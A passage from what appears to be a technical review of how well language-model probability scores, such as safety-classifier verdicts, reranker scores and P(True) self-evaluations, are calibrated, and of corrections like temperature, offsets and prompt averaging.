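Someone who needs only d can also avoid most of the final computation. *Qwen3 Reranker*, a code example for vLLM, which is software that runs language models, calls it extremely inefficient to compute 151,669 logits and use only two, and describes converting the reranker into an ordinary classifier. Each logit is a weighted sum of the same internal values, so subtracting the weights for "no" from those for "yes" gives a single set of weights that computes d directly. The converted model no longer provides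 the label mass, which matters little after training but would matter more in zero-shot use.

Two labels may be too few for fine distinctions. Zhuang and colleagues found that with only "Relevant" and "Not Relevant", many of the better documents scored close to 1 and were hard to tell apart. Adding "Somewhat Relevant" and changing the top label to "Highly Relevant" raised average nDCG@10 from 0.479 to 0.499. With the same three labels, ranking by the label the model wrote gave 0.399, because many documents tied. They caution that better ranking does not necessarily improve calibration, and that calibrating the ranking scores may require a further transformation.

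### ShieldGemma's smoothed score

A safety filter has to decide whether to block a message, so an order alone is not enough. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ShieldGemma*, trained three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model to say whether a user's request or a chatbot's reply violates a written policy, for example on hate speech or dangerous content. The prompt contains one policy and asks for an answer starting with "Yes" or "No". The training set had 10,500 mostly synthetic examples, labelled by majority vote among three people. The score is

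score = (exp(LL(Yes)/T) + a) / (exp(LL(Yes)/T) + exp(LL(No)/T) + 2a)

where LL is the log-likelihood, T a temperature and a (α in the paper) a constant that is zero or positive. If a is 0, this reduces to the sigmoid of d/T, where d is now the log-likelihood of "Yes" minus that of "No".

A positive a adds the same amount to both labels. To see the effect at T = 1, write m for the label mass and q for the two-way probability, so that p(Yes) = mq. The formula becomes

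score = (m·q + 2a·0.5) / (m + 2a)

This is a weighted average of q and 0.5, with weights m and 2a. The smaller the label mass, the closer the score is to 0.5. With an illustrative a of 0.05:

| p(Yes) | p(No) | Score with a = 0 | Score with a = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.68 |

The second case ranks above the third without smoothing and below it with smoothing. So smoothing can change the order of cases, which a temperature or an offset cannot. It is a sensible precaution when the label mass is sometimes tiny. When the label mass is always close to 1, as it should be after training, setting a to 0.05 only squeezes every score into the range 0.05 to 0.95. It doesn't correct for a lean towards one label, because it never moves a score across 0.5.

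For their published results, Zeng and colleagues used a = 0 and T = 1, which gives the plain two-way score. They ran each policy separately and took the highest score as the overall score. Their table lists F1 and AUPRC. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged cases that are violations) and recall (the share of violations that the filter flags), at the threshold that maximises it. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises precision over all thresholds and so measures how well the scores rank violations above other cases.

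| Model | OpenAI Moderation: F1 / AUPRC | ToxicChat: F1 / AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 2B | 0.812 / 0.887 | 0.704 / 0.778 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.821 / 0.907 | 0.694 / 0.782 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 0.805 / 0.886 | 0.729 / 0.811 |
| Llama Guard 7B (Meta) | 0.758 / 0.847 | 0.616 / 0.626 |
| GPT-4, not trained for the task | 0.705 / – | 0.683 / – |

These are good detection results, but neither measure tests calibration. Users will also get the best F1 only if they can find the threshold that produces it. Zeng and colleagues warn that the models may be too conservative and advise users to adjust the threshold.

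The image version, *ShieldGemma 2* (2025), uses the same formula on a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. On Google's own test images, training the model for this task raised its F1 from 82.5% to 88.6% for sexual content, from 84.2% to 93.7% for dangerous content, and from 80.1% to 85.0% for violence. Using the "Yes" or "No" output directly, without choosing a threshold, lowered F1 by only 0.8%.

### An order, a threshold or a probability

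That loss may not stay small on other data. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) tested the text versions of ShieldGemma with a fixed threshold of 0.5. On SafeRLHF, a set of chatbot replies, the 2B model had an AUPRC of 90.9% but an F1 of only 26.2%. Given the high AUPRC, an F1 that low implies that the model flagged only around 15% of the unsafe replies. The 9B model had a slightly lower AUPRC, 88.4%, but its F1 was 62.7%. A lower threshold would raise the 2B model's F1 substantially, but choosing one requires labelled examples from similar data.

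Ranking requires only the order of the scores, so any transformation that preserves the order is harmless. Filtering also requires a threshold, but the scores can be badly calibrated as long as someone has tuned the threshold on suitable cases. With calibrated probabilities, a user can set the threshold knowing only how bad one kind of error is relative to the other. If letting a violation through is 20 times as bad as blocking a harmless message, the filter should block whenever the probability of a violation is above 1/21, or about 0.05. Adding up the probabilities over a day's messages would also estimate the number of violations. Both calculations can be far off if the scores only rank well.

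Better calibration can also help a tuned threshold work on new data. In *UniGuard* (2026), a small safety classifier decides a case itself if its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise passes the case to a person or a stronger model. When the training objective included a calibration term, the classifier decided 73% to 78% of cases on three unfamiliar benchmarks, using a threshold tuned on development data. Without that term, it was accurate on the cases it decided but decided far fewer.

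### How well calibrated trained safety classifiers are

The broadest measurement is by Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*. They used the two-way score to test nine safety classifiers, not including ShieldGemma, on 12 datasets. They computed ECE from each classifier's confidence in the more probable label. For user requests, average ECE ranged from 14.4% for WildGuard to 28.5% for the first Llama Guard. For chatbot replies, it ranged from 11.4% for MD-Judge to 28.0% for a HarmBench classifier. Confidence was mostly above 90%, higher than accuracy justified.

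The averages combine very different results from individual datasets. WildGuard's ECE was 4.4% on one set of requests and 33.8% on another, and Llama Guard's ranged from 9.0% to 68.1%. On requests written to get around safety training, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% and an ECE of 34.9%. An F1 that high means at least 86.6% of its verdicts were right, so overconfidence can account for at most 13.4 points of the ECE. If both figures are correct, most of the error here came from underconfidence.

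Some scores that are meant to rate a reply also partly reflect the request. When Liu and colleagues replaced chatbot replies with a blank space, which is harmless after any request, Llama Guard 3 gave the blank reply a 62.9% chance of being safe after safe requests but only 16.4% after unsafe ones.

Simple corrections helped only a little. Liu and colleagues fitted a temperature for each model on one dataset and applied it to the rest. WildGuard's average ECE on requests fell from 14.4% to 14.0%, while MD-Judge's on replies rose from 11.4% to 14.5%. Correcting for each model's bias, estimated from an empty input, lowered average ECE on requests for five of six models but raised WildGuard's to 24.1%. On replies, it raised MD-Judge's to 33.3%. A single temperature or offset can't fix errors that differ this much between datasets.

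Newer classifiers do better, though the different test sets make comparisons rough. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports that training for robustness cut the ECE of Llama Guard models by 35% to 40% on BeaverTails, a set of chatbot replies, but the average ECE over all the models was still 0.287 after this training. LLaDA-Guard, by Lek and colleagues, estimates the likelihood of the text given each label, "unsafe" or "safe", instead of the likelihood of each label given the text. This forces the model to account for the whole text, not just a few suspicious words. It then applies the sigmoid to the difference between the two log-likelihoods. By Bayes' rule, the sigmoid's output is the probability of "unsafe" only if half of all texts are unsafe, so other base rates need an offset. LLaDA-Guard's average ECE was 0.088, against 0.138 for Qwen3Guard, a conventional classifier.

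Some newer classifiers don't use label words. Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, trained a small output layer that compares a model's internal summary of a conversation with learned reference points for safe and harmful content. On chatbot replies, its average F1 was 77.3%, against 76.6% for a larger classifier that writes its reasoning before the verdict. When Na had the larger classifier reason again from scratch, it changed only 2.5% of its verdicts on text and 7.8% on images.

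Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, found that reasoning before answering pushes the label's probability towards 0 or 1 in classifiers trained at Meta. By the time such a model reaches the label, its reasoning has usually stated the conclusion, so the label's probability reflects how well the label agrees with that reasoning, not how uncertain the case is. Averaging the probability over several sampled lines of reasoning recovers some of that uncertainty. On one task, this raised recall at 90% precision by 0.03 to 0.05, with little gain beyond four samples. On another task, having the model give a first verdict, answer specific sub-questions and then give a final verdict raised recall at 90% precision from 0.05 to 0.59. The scores also became less extreme, but that alone doesn't make them calibrated.

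## GPT-3's lean towards one label

Some of the safety classifiers in the previous section leaned towards one label despite being trained on labelled examples. A model without that training can lean much further, and how far depends on the prompt. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) measured this lean in OpenAI's GPT-3 and proposed a correction that requires no labelled data.

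"Calibrate Before Use" tested GPT-3 with 2.7, 13 and 175 billion parameters, both zero-shot and with up to eight solved examples in the prompt. One task was SST-2, where the model labels a film review "Positive" or "Negative" and the more probable word counts as its answer. With four solved examples, changing only their order moved the smallest model's accuracy between 54.3% and 93.4%. Reversing the two examples in another prompt lowered accuracy from 88.5% to 51.3%.

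Zhao and colleagues traced this instability to three biases. GPT-3 favours answers that are frequent in the prompt. On a fact-recall task with four solved examples, 50.2% of the smallest model's answers repeated one of the example answers, but repeating was correct only 24.7% of the time. GPT-3 also favours the answer that comes last in the prompt. After three positive reviews followed by a negative one, it labelled nearly 90% of new reviews negative, although half of them were positive. It also favours common words. On DBPedia, which has 14 equally frequent article categories, it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

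The first two biases come from the solved examples, so the third should be the main one in a zero-shot prompt. But a prompt that ends in "True or False?" names one label last, which might have a similar effect.

Together, the biases usually just shifted GPT-3's scores towards one label. With one SST-2 prompt, GPT-3 gave many negative reviews a score above 0.5 for "Positive". Moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.68 would have given 94% accuracy, so the scores ranked the reviews well even though they were too high.

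### Contextual calibration

Without labelled reviews, a user can't tell that 0.68 is the right threshold. Zhao and colleagues estimate the shift by scoring an input with no content, which should favour neither label. They call the method contextual calibration, and it has four steps:

1. Score both labels for the real input, and rescale the two probabilities so that they add up to 1.
2. Replace the input with "N/A", leave the rest of the prompt unchanged, and score the labels again.
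3. Divide each label's probability from step 1 by its probability from step 2.
4. Choose the label with the larger result.

In one prompt with a negative and a positive example, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% chance of being positive. If a real review scores 0.55 for "Positive" with this prompt, dividing each label's score by its "N/A" probability gives 0.55/0.618 = 0.89 for "Positive" and 0.45/0.382 = 1.18 for "Negative", so the answer changes to "Negative".

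The results of step 3 don't add up to 1, but dividing them by their sum turns them into probabilities. Write p for the review's score and c for the score of the empty input. The corrected odds are then

(p/c) / ((1 − p)/(1 − c)) = (p/(1 − p)) · ((1 − c)/c)

Taking logarithms gives d − d₀, where d₀ = ln(c/(1 − c)) is the log-odds of the empty input. With two labels, contextual calibration therefore amounts to setting the offset b from the second section to −d₀. Here d₀ is 0.48, so a score of 0.75 becomes sigmoid(1.10 − 0.48), or 0.65.

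The general formula in the paper is different. It puts the results of step 3 through a softmax instead of dividing them by their sum. This keeps their order, so the chosen label is the same, but the probability is not:

| Score before correction | Divided by the sum | Softmax |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| 0.618 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.83 |

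With this empty input, the softmax version cannot give a score above 0.84 or below 0.06. It distorts scores even when there is no lean to correct. If the empty input scores exactly 0.5, a score of 0.95 still becomes 0.86. Zhao and colleagues explain that such corrections usually apply to logits, but OpenAI's interface gave them only probabilities. This doesn't affect their results, because they only used the scores to pick the label with the larger value. For estimating a probability, it is better to subtract d₀ from d.

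### Higher accuracy, but no test of calibration

In their experiments, Zhao and colleagues averaged the probabilities from three inputs with no content: "N/A", an empty string, and the marker that some models use for a hidden word. The table gives zero-shot accuracy in per cent, before and after the correction.

| Task | Labels | GPT-3 2.7B | GPT-3 175B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, film reviews | 2 | 57.2 → 71.4 | 71.6 → 75.8 |
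| RTE, whether a text implies a statement | 2 (True, False) | 44.8 → 49.5 | 57.8 → 57.8 |
| CB, a similar task | 3 (True, False, Neither) | 44.6 → 50.0 | 30.4 → 48.2 |
| AGNews, news topics | 4 | 44.7 → 63.2 | 43.9 → 73.9 |
| TREC, types of question | 6 | 31.0 → 38.8 | 47.4 → 57.4 |
| DBPedia, article categories | 14 | 36.0 → 38.7 | 22.0 → 59.7 |

Some of these gains are very large, but RTE, the only task with just "True" and "False" as labels, gained little. For the largest model, the correction did not change zero-shot accuracy, and with one, four and eight solved examples it changed accuracy by −0.1, +1.7 and −0.7 points. Either the empty input gave a poor offset, or the scores barely separated true statements from false ones, in which case no offset would have helped much. The older GPT-2 got worse on some tasks, including CB, where its zero-shot accuracy fell from 44.6% to 17.9%, but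 on SST-2 it rose from 60.0% to 82.0%.

The choice of empty input also affects accuracy. On SST-2 with one solved example, accuracy was 66.5% without a correction, 69.1% with "the" as the empty input, 74.2% with "N/A" and 79.4% with "the man." Every input tested did better than no correction, but there is no way to tell in advance which will work best.

Zhao and colleagues report only how often the answers were right, so despite the paper's title, these results don't measure calibration in the sense of matching probabilities to frequencies. They compare their method to zeroing a scale before use, and note that this is a different goal from aligning a model's confidence with its accuracy. Removing a lean should improve calibration when the lean is the main error, but accuracy can't show whether it is.

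### Pointwise mutual information

Common words also distort the scores when the possible answers are phrases. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, point out that a model spreads its probability over every possible string, so different ways of saying the same thing compete for it. In one of their examples, the model has to choose what someone should use to submerge himself in water. The right option is "Whirlpool bath", but a model is more likely to write "Bathtub", which isn't on the list. The probability given to "Bathtub" leaves less for "Whirlpool bath", so a worse option with a more common name can score higher.

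Their remedy is to compare each answer's probability after the full prompt with its probability after a short, uninformative piece of the prompt:

score = ln p(answer | full prompt) − ln p(answer | short piece)

For the prompt "The bar closed because", the short piece is "because". The score measures how much more likely the rest of the prompt makes the answer. This is the pointwise mutual information between the prompt and the answer, computed within one type of task.

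The method corrects each answer separately when the answers are phrases. When the labels are always "True" and "False", this amounts to adding the same offset to d for every claim. Contextual calibration also adds a constant offset, but this method estimates it from the short piece.

The results fit this. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions with varied answers, the correction raised the largest GPT-3's accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0%, though on an easier set of science questions it lowered accuracy from 73.5% to 63.3%. On tasks with two fixed labels, the effect was inconsistent:

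| Task | 2.7B | 6.7B | 13B | 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, yes/no questions about a passage | 58.5 → 53.5 | 61.0 → 61.0 | 61.1 → 60.3 | 62.5 → 64.0 |
| RTE | 48.7 → 51.6 | 55.2 → 48.7 | 52.7 → 54.9 | 56.0 → 64.3 |

Always choosing the more common answer gets 62.2% on BoolQ, so only the largest model did better, and only slightly. Holtzman and colleagues also report only accuracy.

### Estimating the offset from real inputs

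An empty input isn't always neutral. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of QNLI, a task where the model decides whether a sentence answers a question. If both the question and the sentence are "N/A", they match, and the model leans towards saying that the sentence answers the question. Subtracting that lean lowered the accuracy of PaLM 2-S, a Google model, from 81.2% to 56.9%. Replacing "N/A" with random words from the task's texts gave only 65.6%.

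True/False prompts may have the same problem. "N/A" isn't a true statement, so a model with no lean could reasonably give "False" a higher probability. A blank chatbot reply is also a poor baseline for measuring lean, because its safety score in the previous section varied widely with the request before it.

Zhou and colleagues use real inputs instead. Their method, batch calibration, averages each label's log-probability over a batch of unlabelled cases and subtracts that average from the label's score in each case. With two labels, this means subtracting the mean of d from each case's d. About ten unlabelled cases were enough for good results. The table shows average accuracy over 13 tasks, with one solved example per label in the prompt.

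| Source of the offset | PaLM 2-S | PaLM 2-L |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 66.2% | 75.2% |
| Empty input | 62.4% | 77.8% |
| Random words | 65.0% | 76.9% |
| Batch of real inputs | 74.4% | 81.1% |

Batch calibration was the best of these on average, although it lowered PaLM 2-L's accuracy on three of the 13 tasks. It also forces the average log-odds to zero, as if true and false cases were about equally common. Suppose only 5 of 100 claims are true, and d is 3 for each true claim and −3 for each false one. The mean is −2.7, and subtracting it raises the score of every false claim from 0.05 to 0.43. Decisions at a threshold of 0.5 stay the same, so accuracy does not change, but the average score rises from 0.09 to 0.45 even though only 5% of the claims are true.

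### Errors that an offset leaves in place

An offset can correct a lean towards one label, but not overconfidence. Suppose a model gives half of all claims a d of 4 and the other half a d of −4, and that 75% of the first group and 25% of the second are true. The scores are 0.98 and 0.02, which are far too extreme but don't lean towards either label. The mean of d is already zero, so batch calibration does nothing, and any other offset would improve one group at the expense of the other. Dividing d by a temperature of about 3.6 would correct the scores. Unlabelled scores alone aren't enough to find this temperature, because a model that was right 98% of the time could produce the same scores.

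More recent models show both kinds of error. Option letters are a common source of lean. *Calibration in Deep Learning*, a 2023 survey, cites work by Zheng and colleagues that traced models' preference for certain multiple-choice options to a bias towards particular tokens.

Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues measured this lean for True/False questions in *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (September 2026). They asked whether a statement was true or false, listed the options "A. True" and "B. False", and requested only the letter. They then made A stand for False and B for True, and recorded how much the probability of the same verdict changed. The table gives the average size of that change in percentage points, along with ECE on BoolQ and on MMLU, a set of exam questions that they turned into 56,168 true-or-false items.

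| Model | Shift after the swap | ECE, BoolQ | ECE, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 23.2 | 0.265 | 0.145 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.7 | 0.114 | 0.060 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.6 | 0.346 | 0.194 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.0 | 0.218 | 0.131 |

Swapping the arbitrary letters assigned to the verdicts moved the score by about 20 points for Mistral and Llama. The swap also changes which verdict comes first in the list, so the shift could reflect a bias towards a letter, a position, or both.

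Qwen's scores shifted little but had the highest expected calibration error (ECE) on both datasets, while Llama's shifted a lot and had the lowest. Plaud and colleagues note that Qwen's probabilities cluster near 0 and 1, which may explain both the small shift and the high ECE. Even a large lean towards one label hardly moves scores that extreme, and such scores are badly calibrated if the model is often wrong.

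Their remedy, which they used when measuring ECE, is to choose the meanings of A and B at random for each question. Over a whole dataset, a constant preference for one letter then no longer favours either verdict, but each individual score is still off. If the preference is worth 0.5 in log-odds, a claim that should score 0.75 gets 0.83 when the preferred letter means "True" and 0.65 when it means "False". Running both versions and averaging d, as the second section suggests, avoids this but requires a second run.

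The study is mainly about how to check calibration when an interface hides the probabilities, and it uses an offset for this purpose too. Some interfaces let users add a constant to a token's logit. If the model always picks the likelier of the two letters, subtracting ln(t/(1 − t)) from the logit of the letter that means True makes the model choose that letter exactly when the letter's original two-way score is at least t. One such query per question is enough to estimate the calibration error if t varies across questions.

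### Rewording the prompt

*Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (Weng, Li and Martin, 2026) tested how much a prompt's wording matters beyond the choice of letters. Seven vision-language models labelled content "U" for unsafe or "S" for safe, using 15 prompts that described the same task and required the label as the first token. Some prompts asked only for the label, while others allowed a short explanation after it. The models judged 2,037 images from UnsafeBench, 38% of them unsafe, and 4,031 pairs of an image and a request from HoliSafe-Bench, 43% of them unsafe.

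Weng and colleagues computed the standard deviation of each input's 15 scores and averaged it over all inputs. This average ranged from 0.16 to 0.30 across combinations of model and benchmark. Differences in wording among prompts that allowed the same kind of reply accounted for 87% of the variation. Inputs whose scores varied more were also harder to classify. For Qwen3-VL-8B on UnsafeBench, the error rate was 16.6% for the tenth of images with the least variation and 45.8% for the tenth with the most.

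The scores were also much too extreme. In each of the 14 combinations, average confidence with the typical prompt was 17.5 to 33.7 percentage points higher than accuracy. On UnsafeBench, Gemma 3 had an average confidence of 99.1% but was right 74.9% of the time, and 94.5% of its errors had a confidence above 90%.

This makes the study a good test of how much an offset can improve calibration. Weng and colleagues picked one prompt at random before seeing any results and applied batch calibration to it. Average ECE fell only from 0.231 to 0.229, and ECE rose in nine of the 14 combinations. Both benchmarks are fairly evenly split between safe and unsafe, so unequal base rates are unlikely to be the main reason the offset helped so little. A more likely reason is that an offset can't make overconfident scores less extreme.

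Averaging the probabilities from all 15 prompts worked much better, reducing average ECE to 0.136 without any labels. In 13 of the 14 combinations, it also had a lower log loss (the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome) than even the best single prompt. Averaging three prompts typically achieved 60% of the improvement in log loss that 15 prompts gave over a single prompt.

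Averaging probabilities probably helps because it partly corrects overconfidence, as a temperature does. If two wordings give 0.98 and 0.10, their average is 0.54, which reflects the disagreement. Averaging d instead gives 0.70, because the more extreme score counts for more. When Weng and colleagues compared 13 ways of combining the prompts, averaging the probabilities had the lowest log loss in 12 of the 14 combinations, and averaging the log-odds in only one. So averaging d works for cancelling a constant preference for a letter, but averaging probabilities seems better across different wordings.

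The scores averaged over the 15 prompts were still not well calibrated. Weng and colleagues compared them with giving every input a constant score of 0.403, the share of unsafe images in UnsafeBench's training data. The averaged scores did better than the constant on UnsafeBench, with a log loss of 0.624 against 0.666, but worse on HoliSafe-Bench, with 0.743 against 0.685, even though they ranked unsafe inputs above safe ones more often than not on that benchmark.

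## P(True): asking a model whether its own answer is correct

The vision-language models in the last section were far too confident with a typical zero-shot prompt, but P(True) has a better reputation. For example, *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) says the score is well calibrated, citing the 2022 work that introduced P(True). Two experiments in that work had quite different results, one using answers that researchers supplied and the other using answers the model produced itself.

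### The prompt

Kadavath and colleagues, at Anthropic, mostly used base models, with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. The larger ones were usually well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, even zero-shot. Since answering these questions only requires comparing the options, the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above" to test whether a model could judge an answer on its own merits. Accuracy and calibration both fell sharply because even the 52B model was biased against that option, and twenty solved examples didn't help.

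They then asked about one answer at a time. With a new question filled in, the prompt looks like this:

```
Question: Which river flows through Vienna?
Proposed Answer: the Danube
Is the proposed answer:
 (A) True
 (B) False
The proposed answer is:
```

P(True) comes from the probabilities of "(A)" and "(B)", not of the words "True" and "False", so the letter and position biases described earlier can affect every score.

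### Answers that researchers supplied

The first experiment used the exam questions of MMLU and BIG-Bench, a large and varied collection of tasks. Exactly half the proposed answers were correct, and the rest were random picks from the wrong options. On BIG-Bench, the 52B model's scores closely matched how often the answers were correct, except near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident. Results on MMLU were similar, and calibration generally improved with model size.

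This is a favourable test because a model that assigns 0.5 whenever it has no idea will be right on average, and many of the wrong options are easy to reject.

### Answers the model produced itself

The second experiment used five tasks: trivia questions (TriviaQA), filling in a missing word in a passage (Lambada), arithmetic, school mathematics problems with written solutions (GSM8k) and short Python programs (HumanEval). The model sampled an answer at a temperature of 1 and then judged it using the prompt above.

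The 52B model's P(True) scores clearly separated right answers from wrong ones. Its answers that scored above 0.5 were far more likely to be correct than its answers overall, and this advantage grew with model size. But the zero-shot scores were poorly calibrated. Typical answers scored close to 0.5, and nearly all the arithmetic answers scored above 0.5.

The prompt described as "zero-shot" contained six solved examples, three true and three false, that the researchers had written by hand. The examples didn't come from the task being tested, but the prompt is still few-shot by the definitions in the GPT-3 paper. The even split between true and false may have pulled the scores towards 0.5.

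Calibration became reasonably good when the prompt contained twenty examples from the same task, each with the correct verdict. Kadavath and colleagues found that additional examples mostly improved calibration and improved AUROC much less. The examples probably adjust the model's probabilities much as a temperature and an offset would, by showing it roughly how often answers to this kind of question are right.

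On GSM8k and HumanEval, a prompt with six examples seems to have been better than one with twenty at identifying correct answers, possibly because the answers in those tasks are long.

### Why a model's own answers are harder to judge

A model's own wrong answers are usually harder for it to identify as wrong than randomly chosen ones, because it tends to produce answers to which it assigns a high probability. Suppose that, when asked for the third president of the United States, a model gives Thomas Jefferson a probability of 50%, James Monroe 40% and everyone else combined 10%. Four in five of its wrong answers will be Monroe, which it can barely distinguish from the right answer. A wrong option drawn at random from a list could easily be Barack Obama, which the model would readily classify as wrong.

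The 2022 results fit this explanation. When models of different sizes judged each other's answers, the smaller models' answers were easier to classify, whatever the size of the judge.

Selection explains why ranking is harder, but not why calibration is poor. In the example, a model could score Jefferson at 0.5 and Monroe at 0.4 and be perfectly calibrated over many such questions. Calibration suffers when the same mistake affects both the answer and its evaluation. A model that has learned a popular misconception will tend to give it as an answer and then give it a high probability of being true.

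*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself* (Phalod, 2026) tested five small models, each of which picked an answer to a multiple-choice question and then judged it. The score was the sigmoid of the log-odds over all spellings of "True" and "False". For Qwen2.5-7B, AUROC was 0.886 on ARC-Challenge, a set of hard science questions, but only 0.667 on TruthfulQA, whose questions target common misconceptions. Two other models did no better than chance on TruthfulQA. One of them, TinyLlama, scored 0.363, which means it tended to rate its wrong answers higher than its right ones. The prompt ended in a space, which the second section advises against, and this may have contributed to the bad results.

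Chat models also tend to give an answer a higher P(True) when it appears to be their own. Base models have no reliable way to tell whether they wrote a piece of text, but a chat model's prompt marks which turns are its own. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, placed the same answer in either the model's turn or the user's. Averaged over six open models, P(True) was 0.158 higher in the model's turn, and the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.098 higher. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the increases were 0.076 and 0.077. Selection can't explain these differences, because they tested all four options of each MMLU question, including options the model would never have chosen.

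They recommend presenting the model's answer as if the user had written it. This requires no labelled data and never raised ECE in their tests, but it hardly lowered ECE for some models. For Qwen3 4B, for example, it reduced P(True) by 0.164 on average but left ECE almost unchanged.

### Showing the model five of its answers

Kadavath and colleagues also tried sampling five answers, listing them all in the prompt as "brainstormed ideas", and then asking about one of them. This improved the scores significantly on trivia, Lambada and arithmetic, but less on GSM8k and HumanEval.

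The list shows the model how often it gives each answer. If Jefferson appears three times and Monroe once, that is evidence for Jefferson, which a prompt with a single proposed answer doesn't contain. In the six handwritten examples for this version of the prompt, the proposed answer appears three times among the five ideas in every true example and only once in every false one. Some of the improvement with this prompt may therefore come from the examples teaching the model to count repeats.

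Counting repeats works poorly for long answers, because two correct programs are seldom identical. In the paper's appendix, the variety in a model's answers predicted fairly well which trivia questions it would get wrong. On HumanEval, variety became less informative as models grew, because larger models wrote many different correct programs.

### P(IK): predicting success before answering

P(True) needs a proposed answer, but Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, from the question alone. They added a new output to the model and read it at the last token of the question. For each training question, they sampled 30 answers. If 20 were right, the question entered the training data 20 times with the label "know" and 10 times with "don't know", so the ideal prediction was 0.67. P(IK) doesn't compare the scores of two labels, and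 training it requires a large set of questions with known answers.

The table shows how well the 52B model's P(IK) predicted whether it would get more than half of its sampled answers right.

| Task | AUROC, trained on TriviaQA only | AUROC, trained on every task except GSM8k | Brier score, trained on TriviaQA only | Brier score, trained on every task except GSM8k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
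| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| Lambada | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8k | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

After training on trivia alone, the model was better at ranking arithmetic questions than trivia questions, but its Brier score on arithmetic was worse. On Lambada, its predicted probabilities were uniformly low, and its Brier score was 0.431. Answering 0.5 every time would give 0.25. So even an output trained to be a probability can lose its calibration on a new task while still ranking well.

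P(IK) also responds to information in the prompt. It rose from 18% to 78% on an obscure question about which state founded a rodeo hall of fame in 2013 when a Wikipedia article containing the answer came before the question. However, P(IK) measures general difficulty more than self-knowledge. When two 12B models with different training data took the same trivia test, the first model's P(IK) averaged 0.463 on questions that only it got right and 0.408 on questions that only the other model got right.

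More recent work suggests that training the whole model isn't necessary. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained linear classifiers on models' internal activations, taken after the question and before any answer. In models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, classifiers trained on trivia also predicted success on other sets of knowledge questions better than the models' stated confidence did.

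### Ten open models in six languages

The multilingual study by Yeom and colleagues, from October 2026, tested P(True) on models' own answers at a much larger scale. It used ten instruction-tuned open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and three benchmarks with 960 questions each: TriviaQA, MMMLU (a translated version of MMLU) and LSQA (a new set of questions about the history, geography and culture of particular language areas). The question, the requested answer and the instruction to judge it could each be in any of six languages. This produced about a million answers and 6.2 million P(True) scores.

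The prompt contained the question, the proposed answer, and an instruction to judge whether the answer was correct by replying only "True" or "False". It included no solved examples. The last column of the table gives the Brier score obtained by always predicting the average accuracy.

| Benchmark | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Brier score | Brier score of a constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSQA | 0.511 | 0.799 | 0.270 | 0.274 | 0.250 |
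| MMMLU | 0.523 | 0.691 | 0.369 | 0.377 | 0.249 |
| TriviaQA | 0.316 | 0.822 | 0.287 | 0.287 | 0.216 |

The scores rank answers fairly well, especially on TriviaQA, but they are poor probabilities. Using the overall accuracy as the probability for every answer would give a better Brier score on all three benchmarks.

Changing only the language of the instruction shifted average ECE by up to 0.04 and AUROC by at most 0.02. French instructions gave the lowest ECE on all three benchmarks, and Korean or Chinese instructions gave the highest. Individual scores changed much more. In the most extreme of 109 examples that people had checked, a model gave the correct dates of the Great Fire of London in French. The labels were always the English words "True" and "False", but P(True) for this answer was 1.00 with English or French instructions, 0.18 with Korean, 0.03 with Japanese, 0.0001 with Chinese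 and 0.00000003 with Hindi.

The choice of language can also change how models rank on calibration. With everything in English, Llama 3.2 3B had the second-lowest ECE of the ten models, but it fell to ninth when only the instruction was in another language.

A test with Qwen3-8B illustrates how misleading ECE can be. The model can reason before it answers, and a setting in its prompt format switches this reasoning on or off. Yeom and colleagues scored the same LSQA answers under both settings, but they read the first token each time, so the model never reasoned under either one.

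| Setting | Median P(True) | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | 1.000 | 0.236 | 0.238 | 0.862 |
| Reasoning on | 0.516 | 0.143 | 0.270 | 0.572 |

ECE alone would favor the second setting, even though its scores hardly distinguish right answers from wrong ones. About half the answers were correct, so scores near 0.5 have a low ECE almost automatically. The scores probably fail to separate the answers for the same reason as with Qwen in the second section, which is that with reasoning on, the first token is part of the reasoning rather than the label.

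### High scores for answers that can't all be right

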